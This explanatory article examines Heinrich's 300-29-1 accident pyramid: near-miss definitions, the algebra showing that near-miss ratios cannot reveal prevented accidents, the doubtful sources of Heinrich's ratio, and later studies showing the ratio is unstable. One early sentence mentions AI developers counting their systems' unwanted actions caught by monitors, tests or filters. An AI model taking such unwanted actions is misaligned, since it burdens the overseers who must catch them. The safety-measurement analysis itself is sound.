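# Near-miss ratios and the Heinrich safety pyramid as evidence of prevented accidents

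## What are near misses, and what is claimed for them?

A near miss is a hazardous event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because something stopped it. For example, a beam slips from a crane and lands a metre from a worker, or a train passes a red signal but halts before it reaches another train. Railways, airlines, factories and hospitals collect reports of such events, mainly because serious accidents are rare in any one place, so learning only from accidents would be slow and people would be badly hurt in the meantime.

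Many safety managers also calculate a ratio of near misses to serious accidents. The practice goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Textbooks and posters usually draw his ratio as a pyramid, with one serious injury at the top and a broad layer of harmless mishaps at the bottom. Artificial intelligence developers now keep similar counts of their systems' unwanted actions that a monitor, test or filter caught in time. Working out what can be concluded from such counts takes a few definitions and a little algebra.

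### The terms, on a hospital ward

In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a qualitative study of incident reporting in health care, a nurse describes someone on a hectic shift grabbing the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, noticing the mistake when about to hang it, and putting it back. The nurse had learned that this was a near miss and should be reported, but said "we would drown in paperwork if we did that."

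Picking up the wrong bag is the hazardous event. The conditional probability of harm is the chance that this event injures a patient. It depends partly on luck (the two fluids may be so alike that the swap does not matter) and partly on safeguards, such as the nurse's habit of reading the label. The reporting probability is the chance that somebody notices the event and records it. On this ward, it is evidently close to zero for this kind of event.

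Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could happen, here the number of infusions the staff prepare. A ward that prepares twice as many will see about twice as many wrong bags even if its nurses are just as careful. Industry usually measures exposure in hours worked, but the unit varies. *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace*, a literature review, notes that some companies state lost-time injuries per million hours and others per 200,000. The same firm's rate looks five times higher on the first basis than on the second.

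A precursor is an event that completes part of a known sequence leading to an accident. On the ward, a nurse might pick up the wrong bag, hang it on the stand and run the wrong fluid into the vein, injuring the patient. *A Note on Definitions* (2004), from the US National Academy of Engineering, advises against using "precursor" and "near miss" interchangeably. It describes a near miss as a particularly severe precursor, one that needed only one further event to become an accident. By that definition, picking up the wrong bag is a precursor but perhaps not yet a near miss, since more than one thing still had to go wrong. The nurse's hospital evidently used the looser definition, as do most people who draw the pyramid, and counted any hazardous event without harm as a near miss.

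These differences in definition affect how many near misses are recorded. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (the US workplace safety regulator) and the National Safety Council define near misses as unplanned events that did no damage but could have, a definition reproduced in the University of Utah's *A near miss*. The review of safety communication found a second, wider usage that also includes unsafe acts and conditions, which on the ward might mean two look-alike bags on one shelf. A hospital that switched to the wider usage would record more near misses the following month even if its care had not changed.

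There is also no obviously correct threshold for reporting a near miss. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that a high threshold misses significant events, especially those nobody anticipated, while a low one can overwhelm the reporting system with false alarms.

### The pyramid

Heinrich's pyramid divides a group of 330 accidents into three layers. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, quotes the accompanying definitions, which stayed nearly the same through all four editions of Heinrich's book.

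| Layer | Number | What Heinrich put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Major injury | 1 | Any case that someone reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner |
| Minor injury | 29 | A scratch, bruise or cut of the kind that needs first aid |
| No-injury accident | 300 | An unplanned movement of a person, object or substance, such as a slip or a flying object, that could have injured someone |

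The injuries in the top layer are much milder than most people suppose. Heinrich wrote that the great majority of his major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. Manuele recalls a speaker who mislabeled every layer, telling an audience that the 1 was a fatality, the 29 were serious injuries and the 300 were unsafe acts.

### Four claims

People who cite the pyramid may have any of four claims in mind:

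1. The ratio of near misses to serious accidents is fixed.
2. Minor and serious events have the same causes.
3. Cutting the number of events at the base cuts the number at the top.
4. A count of near misses shows how many accidents somebody prevented.

They are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

The caption of the U.S. Air Force's *Too many incidents*, a graphic of Heinrich's triangle, presents a fixed ratio as a forecast, in which 29 minor injuries will occur for every 300 near misses and one serious injury for every 29 minor injuries. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care in India, notes that people call the ratio a "law" although it was only an estimate. To establish a law, researchers would have to count every layer of the triangle using the same definitions, in many workplaces over many years, and find the same proportions each time.

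The common-cause hypothesis is the claim that near misses and accidents have the same causes. Heinrich held that, in average cases, the main causes of no-injury accidents are identical to those of major injuries. The International Railway Safety Council's *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018) states without qualification that near misses will have the same underlying causes as accidents. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) says more cautiously that similar networks of influencing factors may contribute to both. Testing the hypothesis requires establishing and comparing the causes of near misses and accidents from the same activity, because counting them does not show what caused them.

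Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argued that nobody had yet done this properly, because earlier studies had confused how severe events were, how often they happened and what caused them. She then tried it herself, sorting 240 incidents from one British railway company into injuries and deaths, damage, and near misses, and assigning them 750 causal factors from a scheme of 21 types. Only three types (knowledge-based errors, training and procedures) turned up in significantly different proportions across the three groups. Wright called this qualified support for the hypothesis, but with 240 incidents spread over three groups and 21 types of cause, a test can easily miss a real difference. Some of her data also came from management reports and some from a voluntary scheme, and a manager and a train driver may name different causes for the same sort of event.

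Frank Bird and George Germain, who published a pyramid of their own in the 1960s, thought that if minor events and deaths have the same causes, fewer minor events will mean fewer deaths. According to Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, they later wrote that preventing near misses and minor incidents shrinks the pyramid and reduces serious incidents in proportion.

*Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion using statistics. In US labour data, it finds that the number of accidents falls with severity along a power law, meaning that each doubling of severity divides the number of accidents by the same factor. It takes this as a sign that one process generates both small and large accidents, and concludes that reducing the minor ones will reduce accidents of every severity, including deaths. But the curve was fitted to past accidents, when nobody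 was trying to reduce only the minor ones. It is disputed whether the same proportions would hold during a campaign against small accidents in particular, and Manuele calls the belief that they do a myth. Testing it would require counts of serious accidents from a place where minor events fell.

The strongest claim is that near misses show how many accidents were prevented. A factory that logs 3,000 near misses in a year might divide by 300 and credit its safety programme with preventing ten serious injuries. This is a mistake even on Heinrich's own numbers. His 300 harmless accidents occur alongside one major injury and 29 minor ones, not in place of them, so 3,000 would indicate that about ten major and 290 minor injuries did happen. Claiming that accidents were prevented requires an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard, which neither the ratio nor the count provides.

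### The algebra of the ratio

Let N be the number of hazardous events of one kind in some period. Each ends in harm with probability q, the conditional probability of harm. Staff report each harmless one with probability r, the reporting probability. Then, on average:

- harms = Nq
- reported near misses = N(1 − q)r
- near-miss ratio = N(1 − q)r ÷ Nq = r(1 − q)/q

The number of hazardous events, N, cancels out of the near-miss ratio. A factory with ten times as many hazardous events and injured workers as its neighbour will have the same ratio if q and r are the same in both. So a stable ratio is no evidence about how dangerous a place is.

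The formula assumes that every harm is recorded. If only a share s of harms is recorded, the ratio becomes r(1 − q)/(qs). In hospitals r is probably well below s, since *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* notes that workload, fear and reporting culture suppress reports of near misses more than reports of harm. For simplicity, this example sets s to 1 and assumes 1,000 wrong bags in a year.

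| Case | N | q | r | Harms | Reported near misses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 30% | 10 | 297 | about 30 |
| Ten times as many events | 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 100 | 2,970 | about 30 |
| Staff report twice as readily | 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 10 | 594 | about 60 |
| Events are half as likely to harm | 1,000 | 0.5% | 30% | 5 | about 299 | about 60 |

The ratio doubles in both of the last two rows. In one, staff fill in more forms and patients are no safer. In the other, a better check at the bedside has spared five people from harm. Someone who watches only the ratio cannot tell these cases apart. They can be told apart by the number of harms, 10 against 5, as long as the number of hazardous events has stayed the same.

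That condition matters because nobody on the ward observes N. Suppose that q halves while N doubles to 2,000, perhaps because the hospital has become busier. The ward then has 10 harms and 597 reports, almost the same as the ward where staff only reported more. The two counts can't distinguish these cases because three quantities are unknown.

Rebbitt recommends the ratio for a different purpose. He suggests that a company compare reports of near misses and hazards with injuries and property damage at each of its sites, to see how well reporting works there. This treats the ratio as a measure of r, which is sensible where q is much the same at every site. It would not be sensible for comparing a warehouse with a chemical plant, because q would differ and the site with less dangerous accidents would appear to report more diligently even if it did not.

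The same uncertainty affects Heinrich's numbers. His pyramid has 300 harmless accidents for 30 injuries of any size, a ratio of 10, but it doesn't show what fraction of harmless accidents his sources captured. If they captured all of them, q, the share of accidents that caused injury, was 1 in 11, or about 9%. If they captured only one in ten, q was about 1%.

The words "of one kind" in the definition of N also matter, because different hazards have very different values of q and a pyramid built from all the accidents in a workplace averages over them. Manuele imagines a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. Heinrich's ratios would absurdly give him a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

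Reducing the harmless events at the base of the pyramid can also fail to reduce the harms at the top by much. Suppose that 900 of a ward's 1,000 wrong bags involve mild fluids, with a 0.1% chance of harm, and 100 involve dangerous ones, with a 9% chance. The expected number of harms is 0.9 from the mild fluids and 9 from the dangerous ones, or 9.9 in all. A campaign that eliminated every mix-up of mild fluids would remove about 91% of the harmless events but only about 9% of the harms. This would be true even if both kinds of mix-up had the same causes, such as hurry and similar labels.

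Everything so far has relied on having some harms to count. If harms occur independently, a ward that should expect ten a year will have five or fewer about one year in fifteen by chance alone, and its managers may wrongly conclude that it has become safer. If q is 1 in 100,000, a ward with 1,000 events should expect 0.01 harms, or 0.005 with a safeguard that halves q. With or without the safeguard, the ward will almost certainly record no harms, so the ratio can't be computed because its denominator is zero. Counting reports wouldn't reveal the improvement either, because when q is this small the number of reports is very nearly N times r, and halving q barely changes it.

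*The fair reward problem* (2019) makes a similar point about industries such as nuclear power, where accidents are so rare that their absence is a poor, noisy measure of performance. Nuclear power has had few actual accidents but hundreds of non-negligible precursors. The higher a precursor's conditional probability of ending in an accident, q, the closer the call. An analyst has to estimate q separately for each event, because a count of events does not provide it.

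## Where did Heinrich's 300-29-1 ratio come from?

Herbert William Heinrich (1886–1962) was an engineer without academic training. He worked with machinery, went to sea, and passed his engineer's exam while sailing. In 1913 he joined the Travelers Insurance Company of Hartford, Connecticut, where he stayed until he retired in 1956. Carsten Busch, a safety specialist who has studied Heinrich's life and papers, tells the story in *Revisiting Heinrich's Impact on Safety*, an interview on the podcast Safety Labs by Slice. When Heinrich joined Travelers, American states were beginning to pass workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries at work. Employers bought insurance against the cost, and insurers tried to reduce it by preventing accidents. Busch says Travelers had 400 to 450 safety engineers, who inspected clients' plants, investigated accidents and gave advice.

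These engineers needed to know why accidents happened, and Heinrich thought that nobody was collecting the figures. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich (1929) told actuaries that the insurers' "cause-of-accident" code recorded little more than which machine had hurt somebody, and so was not a cause code. If a worker took the guard off a lathe's gears against instructions and got hurt, insurers would classify the accident under metal-working machines, then lathes, then gears. Heinrich considered the cause to be disregard of instruction. He complained that an engineer arriving at a steel mill or a bakery could learn from the records that burns were common there, but not why they happened.

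In the same paper, Heinrich separated the cause, the accident and the injury. For example, a worker does something unsafe (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks an arm (the injury). The later ratio depends on this distinction because it includes accidents that injure nobody. The ratio itself does not appear in the paper.

### The 75,000 cases

Two years later, in *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich (1931) supplied his own figures on causes. He blamed 88% of accidents on the unsafe acts of persons and 10% on unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and considered the other 2% unpreventable. His best-known sample is the one he used for this 88-10-2 split. It consisted of 12,000 cases taken at random from insurers' closed claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records, according to the first edition's description, which Manuele quotes.

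The 12,000 insurance claims among these 75,000 cases could not have produced the 300-29-1 ratio. Heinrich counted any case reported to an insurer as a major injury, so all of the claims would belong in the top layer and give no information about the layers below. If the ratio held, about 3.6 million no-injury accidents would have occurred alongside them, and insurers would have had no reason to open files on those. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a magazine article on Heinrich's legacy, can give the impression that the pyramid rests on the 75,000 cases as the 88% figure does, because it introduces the two together and then states that he reviewed 75,000 cases for his book.

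The 88-10-2 split is also questionable because Heinrich charged each accident either to a person or to a mechanical condition, never both. Manuele contrasts this with figures from Pennsylvania, which could count one accident under both headings. Among the nonfatal injuries in a 1953 study of 91,773 cases, 92% involved a hazardous condition and 93% an unsafe act, so at least 85% must have involved both. Heinrich's rule would have put each of those in a single category, and the lathe example suggests which one he would have chosen. *Compendium Chp 18 Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation* (2021) also questions what the categories mean, given that he allowed only two causes.

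The people who supplied the records had reasons to slant them. Busch remarks that nobody files an insurance claim saying the accident was their own fault, and the safety consultant Judith Erickson told Safety+Health that some supervisors who wrote accident reports had a stake in blaming the employee. James Howe, a former safety official at the United Auto Workers union, thinks Heinrich was probably "accurately reporting bad data." Manuele read more than 1,700 investigation reports during his career and found the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them.

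This weakens the pyramid as well as the 88% figure. Heinrich would have needed good information on the causes of both no-injury accidents and major injuries to know that they mostly have the same causes. But he said in 1929 that no existing code recorded real causes, so someone must have inferred them from the files afterwards.

### The ratio's own source

In the first edition, Heinrich presented 300-29-1 as an estimate from "data now available" of how often accidents with the potential to injure occur. He wrote that finding out how often no-injury accidents happened had taken "a most interesting and absorbing study", and asked readers to imagine the difficulties, since few data existed even on minor injuries. He did not say how many cases the study covered. The 1941 and 1950 editions kept the same sentence. He first gave a number in 1959, 28 years after the book appeared, when he wrote that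 the study had covered "over 5,000 cases".

Manuele compared the editions and found that Heinrich's description of the 330 accidents had changed too.

| Edition | How Heinrich described the 330 accidents | What he gave as the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | They "all have the same cause" | "a most interesting and absorbing study" |
| 1941 | "similar" and "of the same kind" | As in 1931 |
| 1950 | "of the same kind and involving the same person" | As in 1931 |
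| 1959 | As in 1950 | "a study of over 5,000 cases" |

The numbers stayed the same throughout, although each description picks out a different set of accidents. In a dairy with a wet floor, the accidents with the same cause are all those caused by the water, including slips, dropped crates and electric shocks. The accidents of the same kind might be all the slips, whether on water, ice or oil. Adding "the same person" leaves only one worker's slips. It would be a big coincidence if all three sets contained one major injury and 29 minor ones in every 330 accidents. Heinrich did not explain the changes in wording or mention any new data.

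The 1931 wording also makes the common-cause hypothesis true by definition. If an investigator groups accidents that have the same cause, the harmless and serious ones in that group will share it. This is not evidence that the harmless and serious accidents in a whole factory have the same causes.

The 1950 wording is hard to reconcile with any realistic way of collecting data. A worker who slipped once a week would need more than six years to complete a group of 330. If the 5,000 cases were accidents in Heinrich's ratio, they would form only about 15 such groups, with one major injury in each. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 15 runs from about 8 to 25, so even a flawless study of that size could only have shown that there were between about 180 and 540 harmless accidents for each major injury.

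### What the "1" means

Heinrich defined the major injury at the top of the pyramid, the "1", much more broadly than the death many people take it to be. He called this layer "major or lost-time" when he stated the ratio, but his definition explained that not all major injuries led to lost working time, and that those that did would not necessarily bring the worker any compensation. Insurers in the 1920s usually paid even for claims that involved only medical treatment, and Manuele concludes that any injury needing more than first aid would have qualified. A cut that needed stitches from a doctor could therefore count as a major injury even if the worker, a machinist for example, went straight back to work.

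Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries with days away from work in a single year. The director thought this confirmed Heinrich's progression. But all 31 cases belong in the top layer, and the director's figures don't test whether they came with the 899 first-aid cases and 9,300 no-injury accidents that Heinrich's ratio implies. The ratio also can't be used to predict the number of deaths, because Heinrich did not separate deaths from other major injuries.

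The definition also makes the top layer depend on the law. If a state extended compensation to more kinds of injury, employers there would report more cases, and the number of "major injuries" would rise even if the accidents were the same.

### Manuele's case against the ratio

Rebbitt notes that Manuele eventually called the ratio a work of fiction. Manuele's case begins with the missing records. He could not find Heinrich's research, and Dan Petersen, who wrote a fifth edition of the book with Nestor Roos in 1980, said they had worked entirely from the earlier editions. Travelers still had many of Heinrich's papers and some original notes, and sent them to Busch. But Busch does not mention accident records among them, and nobody seems to have been able to recount the 5,000 cases.

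Manuele doubts that such a collection of cases ever existed. If the 5,000 cases followed Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 were accidents that injured nobody. Firms rarely kept files on those accidents, and Heinrich would have needed files detailed enough to sort them by type and by the person involved.

This is a good reason to distrust the number, but it doesn't show that Heinrich made it up. Manuele allows that a special study could have created the files, and Heinrich claimed to have carried out a study. Perhaps someone asked injured workers how often the same thing had happened to them before without hurting them. That would fit the phrase "involving the same person", but the 300 would then have come from workers' memories of events they'd had little reason to remember. This is only a guess, since the books do not describe the method.

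Manuele's example of the tenth-storey fall would still be a valid objection if all of Heinrich's files were found, because the ratio's odds would be wrong for that fall however much data the files contained on slips and bruises.

Manuele also noted that Heinrich used the ratio to say how many careless acts come before a serious injury. In the first edition Heinrich wrote that "a careless act occurs approximately 300 times before a serious injury results", which he softened in 1950 to "several hundred times". This ignores the distinction he made in 1929, because a careless act is a cause and the 300 in the pyramid are accidents. In 1959 he put the acts and the accidents on separate levels, and supposed that 500 to 1,000 or more unsafe acts or exposures to mechanical hazards came before one of the 300 narrow escapes. If every narrow escape took that many, at least 150,000 acts or exposures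 would come before a serious injury, compared with about 300 careless acts in the first edition.

Manuele replies that most serious injuries have no such run-up. Even if the ratio were correct, it would not guarantee one, because it is an average and does not determine the order of events. If each accident independently has a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, there is about a 26% chance of a major injury within the first 100 accidents and about a 37% chance of none in 330. Under the same assumption, a worker who has slipped 50 times without harm is as likely to suffer a major injury on the next slip as on the first.

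Manuele also uses trends in insurance claims to address whether reducing minor injuries reduces serious ones, but that argument does not depend on where Heinrich's ratio came from.

### The replies of Busch and Difford

Busch defended Heinrich in a series of blog posts, *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011) and its sequels, which respond to an earlier booklet by Manuele with much the same criticisms. He used the 1941 edition and thought that its most important word was "similar". On this reading, Heinrich was comparing slips with other slips, so anyone who expects a campaign against slips and trips to prevent a refinery explosion has misunderstood him. The tenth-storey fall is not a counterexample either, because it belongs with other falls from great heights, most of which are fatal.

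This preserves a modest version of the common-cause hypothesis, in which a harmless slip can help an investigator see what might cause a serious accident. The 300-29-1 ratio is still unsupported, since each kind of accident has its own ratio. The fifth edition, which Busch criticises Manuele for overlooking, acknowledges this, noting that the triangle for electricity differs from the one for handling materials.

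The hypothesis also needs a rule for how similar two accidents must be to count as the same kind. If nobody sets that rule in advance, a defender can explain away any harmless accident that wasn't followed by a serious one by calling it the wrong kind, which makes the hypothesis very hard to test.

Busch also defends Heinrich by arguing that he never thought he had found a law. In the 1941 edition, Heinrich admitted that the number of no-injury accidents would probably never be known exactly, and 20 pages later he gave a different ratio of 1 to 82 to 2,553. Busch told Safety Labs by Slice that Heinrich's main audience was managers, for whom safety was a new burden, and that 300-29-1 was a way to communicate with them using a simple figure they could remember.

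Heinrich's wording mostly supports this. He said that analysis "proves" that many harmless accidents occur for every injury, but he only "estimated" the figure of 300. Still, his countdown of careless acts comes close to a forecast, which gave readers some encouragement to take the number literally. If he used the 300 mainly to get managers' attention, that is one more reason not to calculate with it.

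This defence does support Heinrich's practical advice. He thought it was a mistake to base accident prevention largely on the analysis of major accidents, because minor injuries held the most valuable clues to causes. For this to be good advice, minor events have to be more common than serious ones and share at least some of their causes, but it makes little difference whether there are 50 or 300 for each serious one.

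Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, a master's thesis at Lund University, also accuses several contemporary safety writers of cherry-picking and of making unsubstantiated claims about Heinrich. The publisher's description of Busch's *Preventing Industrial Accidents* adds that few of the people who discuss Heinrich's ideas have read him. That may well be true of many who attack or recite "Heinrich's law", but it is not fair to Manuele, who went through four editions line by line.

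Paul Difford, another safety writer, published a reply to Manuele's article in 2012. According to Rebbitt, Difford pointed out that no research or evidence shows Heinrich was wrong. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of fiction, since lost records don't show that Heinrich invented the study. But without the records, no one can confirm the ratio, and a manager who wants to multiply or divide by 300 needs some positive reason to believe it.

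Difford does not seem to want to defend the ratio for that purpose. He doubts that any universal ratio would apply to a specific industry or company, that a drop in minor injuries brings a proportional drop in major ones, and even that all incidents have common causes. He thinks Heinrich's main message was that investigators should look for common causes, which leaves open whether they will find any.

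## Is the ratio of near misses to accidents stable?

Nobody can count Heinrich's accidents again, but other people have drawn new pyramids from their own accident data. If Heinrich found a law, even by luck, their ratios should be close to his.

Rebbitt compares several of these pyramids. Frank Bird led the biggest study, at the Insurance Company of North America. Fletcher (1972) covered plants belonging to one multinational, and Tye (1975) used reports from 2,000 enterprises. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted accidents at individual sites and drew on national labour force surveys. ConocoPhillips Marine, part of an American oil company, produced a pyramid in 2003. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes what Bird and Tye put in each layer.

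| Study | Sample | Layers, from the top down | Events without injury per top-layer case | Events without injury per injury of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | "Over 5,000 cases", by his 1959 account | 1 major injury, 29 minor injuries, 300 no-injury accidents | 300 | 10 |
| Bird, 1969 | 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies | 1 serious or disabling injury, 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage, 600 incidents with no visible injury or damage | 630 | 57 |
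| Fletcher, 1972 | 50 plants in 12 countries | 1 major injury, 19 minor injuries, 175 damage-only accidents and near misses | 175 | 9 |
| Tye, 1975 | 2,000 enterprises | 1 fatal or serious injury, 3 minor injuries, 50 first-aid cases, 80 cases of property damage, 400 near misses | 480 | 9 |
| HSE, food manufacture | One site | 1 reportable injury, 5 other injuries, 148 non-injury accidents (misprinted as 48) | 148 | 24 |
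| HSE, construction | One site | 1 reportable injury, 56 other injuries, 3,569 non-injury accidents | 3,569 | 64 |
| HSE, oil production | One platform | 1 reportable injury, 4 other injuries, 126 non-injury accidents | 126 | 25 |
| HSE, hospital | One hospital | 1 reportable injury, 10 other injuries, 195 non-injury accidents | 195 | 18 |
| Labour force survey, 1990 | British workers | 1 death, 280 major injuries, 1,320 longer absences, 1,975 minor injuries | Not counted | Not counted |
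| Labour force survey, 1995–96 | British workers | 1 death, 207 major injuries, 1,402 longer absences, 2,754 minor injuries | Not counted | Not counted |
| ConocoPhillips Marine, 2003 | The company's marine operations | 1 death, 30 lost-workday cases, 300 recordable injuries, 3,000 near misses (estimated), 300,000 at-risk behaviours (estimated) | 3,000 | 9 |

The last two columns count damage-only accidents together with near misses, because Fletcher did not separate them. They leave out ConocoPhillips's at-risk behaviours, which are not events.

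The figures per top-layer case run from 126 to 3,569, but this comparison is not very informative because the top layers are so different. ConocoPhillips counted deaths there, while HSE counted any injury that employers were legally required to report. Dividing by all injuries instead reduces this problem, and four of the pyramids then give surprisingly similar figures of 9 or 10. Someone who believes in a universal ratio could cite that agreement as evidence.

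This agreement is weaker than it looks, however. ConocoPhillips estimated its near misses, and since each layer is exactly ten times the one above (30, 300, 3,000), an older pyramid may well have influenced the estimate. Heinrich's source is lost. The remaining two differ even on injuries, with Fletcher reporting 19 lesser injuries for each major one and Tye reporting 53. Bird and HSE found between two and seven times as many harmless events per injury as either Fletcher or Tye.

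The labels have also changed as people copied the pyramids. Rebbitt's table lists Tye's 1 as a death, which can't be right because it would mean one death for every three minor injuries. Li and colleagues describe it as a fatal or serious injury. Bird's third layer was property damage in 1969, but in the 1996 version that Rebbitt reproduces, the 30 are "near misses" and the 600 are "incidents (near hits)". A reader of that diagram could take either 30 or 600 as Bird's near-miss figure.

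### How Bird got the 600

Bird's study covered 297 companies in 21 industrial groups, according to a profile of him in Professional Safety (2007). The companies employed 1.75 million people, who worked more than 3 billion hours during the study, or about one year's work each. The profile attributes the 1-10-30-600 ratio to this study but doesn't explain how he counted the bottom layer.

The 600 probably did not come from the accident reports. If all four layers did, 94% of the reports, or about 1.6 million, would have described events that caused no injury or damage, which companies seldom wrote up. If the reports covered only injuries and damage, they would include about 43,000 serious injuries, and the 600 would correspond to some 26 million further incidents, or about 15 per employee, that no company had on file.

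Bird reportedly got the 600 from interviews with workers instead. This makes sense, because people will describe close calls to an interviewer that they would never have put on a form. But it means that he measured the bottom layer differently from the upper layers, and somebody had to scale up what the interviewees remembered to match a workforce of 1.75 million. The result would depend on how far back they could remember and on what the interviewer counted as an incident. The 1,753,498 reports don't make the 600 any more precise.

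Bird's interviews could also explain why he found 57 harmless events per injury, while Fletcher and Tye found 9. Interviews would make people more likely to report harmless events, which would raise the ratio.

### The British figures

HSE carried out its site studies to find out what accidents cost. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, listed five sites when the results came out: a construction site, a creamery, a transport company, a North Sea oil platform and a National Health Service hospital. None of them had a death or a major loss during the study. HSE therefore observed none of the events that most people picture at the top of the pyramid, and its ratios start from reportable injuries.

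Rebbitt's table covers four of the sites, leaving out the transport company. Its figure of 48 non-injury accidents per reportable injury in food manufacture is apparently a misprint for 148. The same row gives 24 non-injury accidents for each injury of any kind, and with six injuries that requires about 144. Even after this correction, construction's figure of 3,569 is 28 times the lowest, which is the oil platform's 126.

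Most of this gap comes from the mix of injuries. The building site had 56 lesser injuries per reportable one, compared with four on the platform. Per injury of any kind, the two sites differ by a factor of only about 2.6. The builders may have had milder accidents, recorded more of their minor injuries, or had fewer serious ones by chance. A single site has so few reportable injuries that one more or one fewer could change its ratio a great deal.

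The studies were meant to add up the cost of accidents, which is a good reason to log every spoiled batch and broken pallet, including those that were never going to hurt anybody. Many of the 3,569 may therefore not have been near misses.

Basford's master's thesis, *The Heinrich Model* (2017), describes a study by Seward and Kestle of the rebuilding of Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. They found a ratio of 1-5-20, or 20 events at the base for each case at the top, compared with more than 3,500 among HSE's builders. Seward and Kestle were not counting the same things as HSE, and their respondents admitted that they did not report near misses consistently. Basford also cites Lander and colleagues (2011), who found more minor injuries than no-injury events, which reverses the lower part of the pyramid. It is more likely that workers left many harmless mishaps unreported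 than that they were hurt in most of their mishaps.

HSE's national figures contain no near misses, so they avoid this problem, but they still change over time. HSE's *The cost to Britain of workplace accidents and work-related ill health* updated its 1990 estimates to 1995/96, and the number of minor injuries per major injury rose from 7 to 13 between the two surveys. Rebbitt concludes that the ratios are shifting and may differ between organisations, though he acknowledges that the definitions may also have varied.

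Rebbitt's comparison of industries is even more extreme, with 0.6 non-injury accidents per injury in British finance and 64 in construction. He credits both figures to HSE's 1999 report, but in his table he credits the 64 to HSE's 1994 report, so they may come from different kinds of study. Either way, the finance figure would mainly reflect record-keeping, because office workers surely stumble without hurting themselves more often than they get hurt, and have no reason to report those stumbles.

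The range is narrower when employers record both layers under the same rules. Rebbitt cites figures from Manuele in which American industries had between 1.38 and 2.70 total injuries and illnesses for each case with lost workdays. Excluding the lost-workday cases themselves, there were between 0.38 and 1.70 milder cases for each one. That is still more than a fourfold difference, and the figures don't include near misses.

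Some users of the pyramid have responded by giving up the fixed numbers. Li and colleagues mention that the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers has collected accident data since 1985 and continually updates its triangles, which would be unnecessary if the ratio were constant. In their study of 484 accidents at a Chinese chemical company, Li and colleagues require only that the least serious level be the largest and the most serious the smallest. They treat an "inverted triangle" as a sign that the company's safety rules are unreasonable. But a company where workshops hide their small accidents would also have an inverted triangle, even if its rules were good.

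### Gallivan's test of the principle

Some health care researchers had proposed evaluating safety measures by counting minor incidents and assuming that serious ones occur in a fixed proportion to them. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (Gallivan and colleagues, 2008) challenged the fixed ratio most directly, using thought experiments and data from hospitals and roads. It argued that a single counterexample disproves a general principle, as one black swan disproves "all swans are white."

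In a thought experiment based on Russian roulette, a six-chamber revolver has one live cartridge, two blanks and three empty chambers. Over many games, deaths, powder burns and escapes settle at a ratio of 1 to 2 to 3. Someone then removes one of the blanks to make the game safer. This halves the burns but leaves the number of deaths unchanged. An evaluator who counted burns and assumed a fixed ratio would report that the change had halved the deaths.

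The ratio in this game was very steady as long as nobody changed the loading. A campaign against minor accidents does change the loading, so a manager's having seen the same ratio year after year is not a good reason to trust it during the campaign.

The second thought experiment shows that the ratio depends on where the lines between categories are drawn. Suppose a hospital sorts newborn babies into normal, underweight and grossly underweight. Weight is continuous, so two cut-offs define the three groups, and the hospital can get any ratio it likes by moving them. It could reproduce Heinrich's ratio by calling the lightest 0.3% grossly underweight and the next 8.8% underweight. Injury severity is similar. A serious injury could be defined as one that leads to three days off work or to a week, and each definition gives a different pyramid for the same accidents.

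Gallivan and colleagues then plotted each group of incidents from three data sets as a point in a triangle. Groups with the same proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes would appear at the same point.

The first data set came from a hospital emergency department. The proportions of patients who died, were admitted or went home differed greatly by type of accident. Gunshot wounds, for example, killed a large share of the patients who had them. These differences rule out a single ratio for all accidents, but they don't show whether the ratio is steady for one type, such as falls on the stairs. The data also covered only patients, so they included no near misses.

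For the second set, they found 11 studies of medication errors in hospitals that graded the errors by severity. They excluded studies based on voluntary incident reports, because staff under-report errors and may be more likely to report serious ones. The results varied so widely that the 95% confidence region around the overall average did not overlap with that of any single study, so chance alone can't explain the differences. Different grading might, particularly because many such studies rate the harm an error could have done, as the actual harm is often invisible. Gallivan and colleagues reply that this supports their point, because a ratio that depends on who does the grading is not constant. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to apply one hospital's ratio to another, but it doesn't settle whether the ratio would be stable in a single hospital with a single set of graders.

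The third set is better for that question. British police use a standard form to record road accidents that injure someone, and Gallivan and colleagues used the national figures for 1993 to 2003. Plotted by year, the ratio moves steadily in one direction, though the points are clustered so tightly that it looks stable at first sight. The share of fatal accidents hardly changed, while the share of serious ones shrank and the share of slight ones grew. As in the roulette example, one layer changed without a matching change in the top layer. The police may have gradually become more willing to classify an injury as slight, which would produce the same drift in the figures, but the ratio would mislead someone using it to evaluate road safety either way.

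They conclude that measures against minor incidents will not necessarily reduce major ones in proportion, and that anyone whose safety policy assumes otherwise should rethink it. They suggest that such measures could even increase major incidents. If hospitals eliminate minor surgical errors, trainee surgeons will have fewer chances to watch experienced colleagues correct them. When the trainees later make their own errors, their patients may be more likely to die. In this example, fewer hazardous events occur, but each one is more likely to cause harm.

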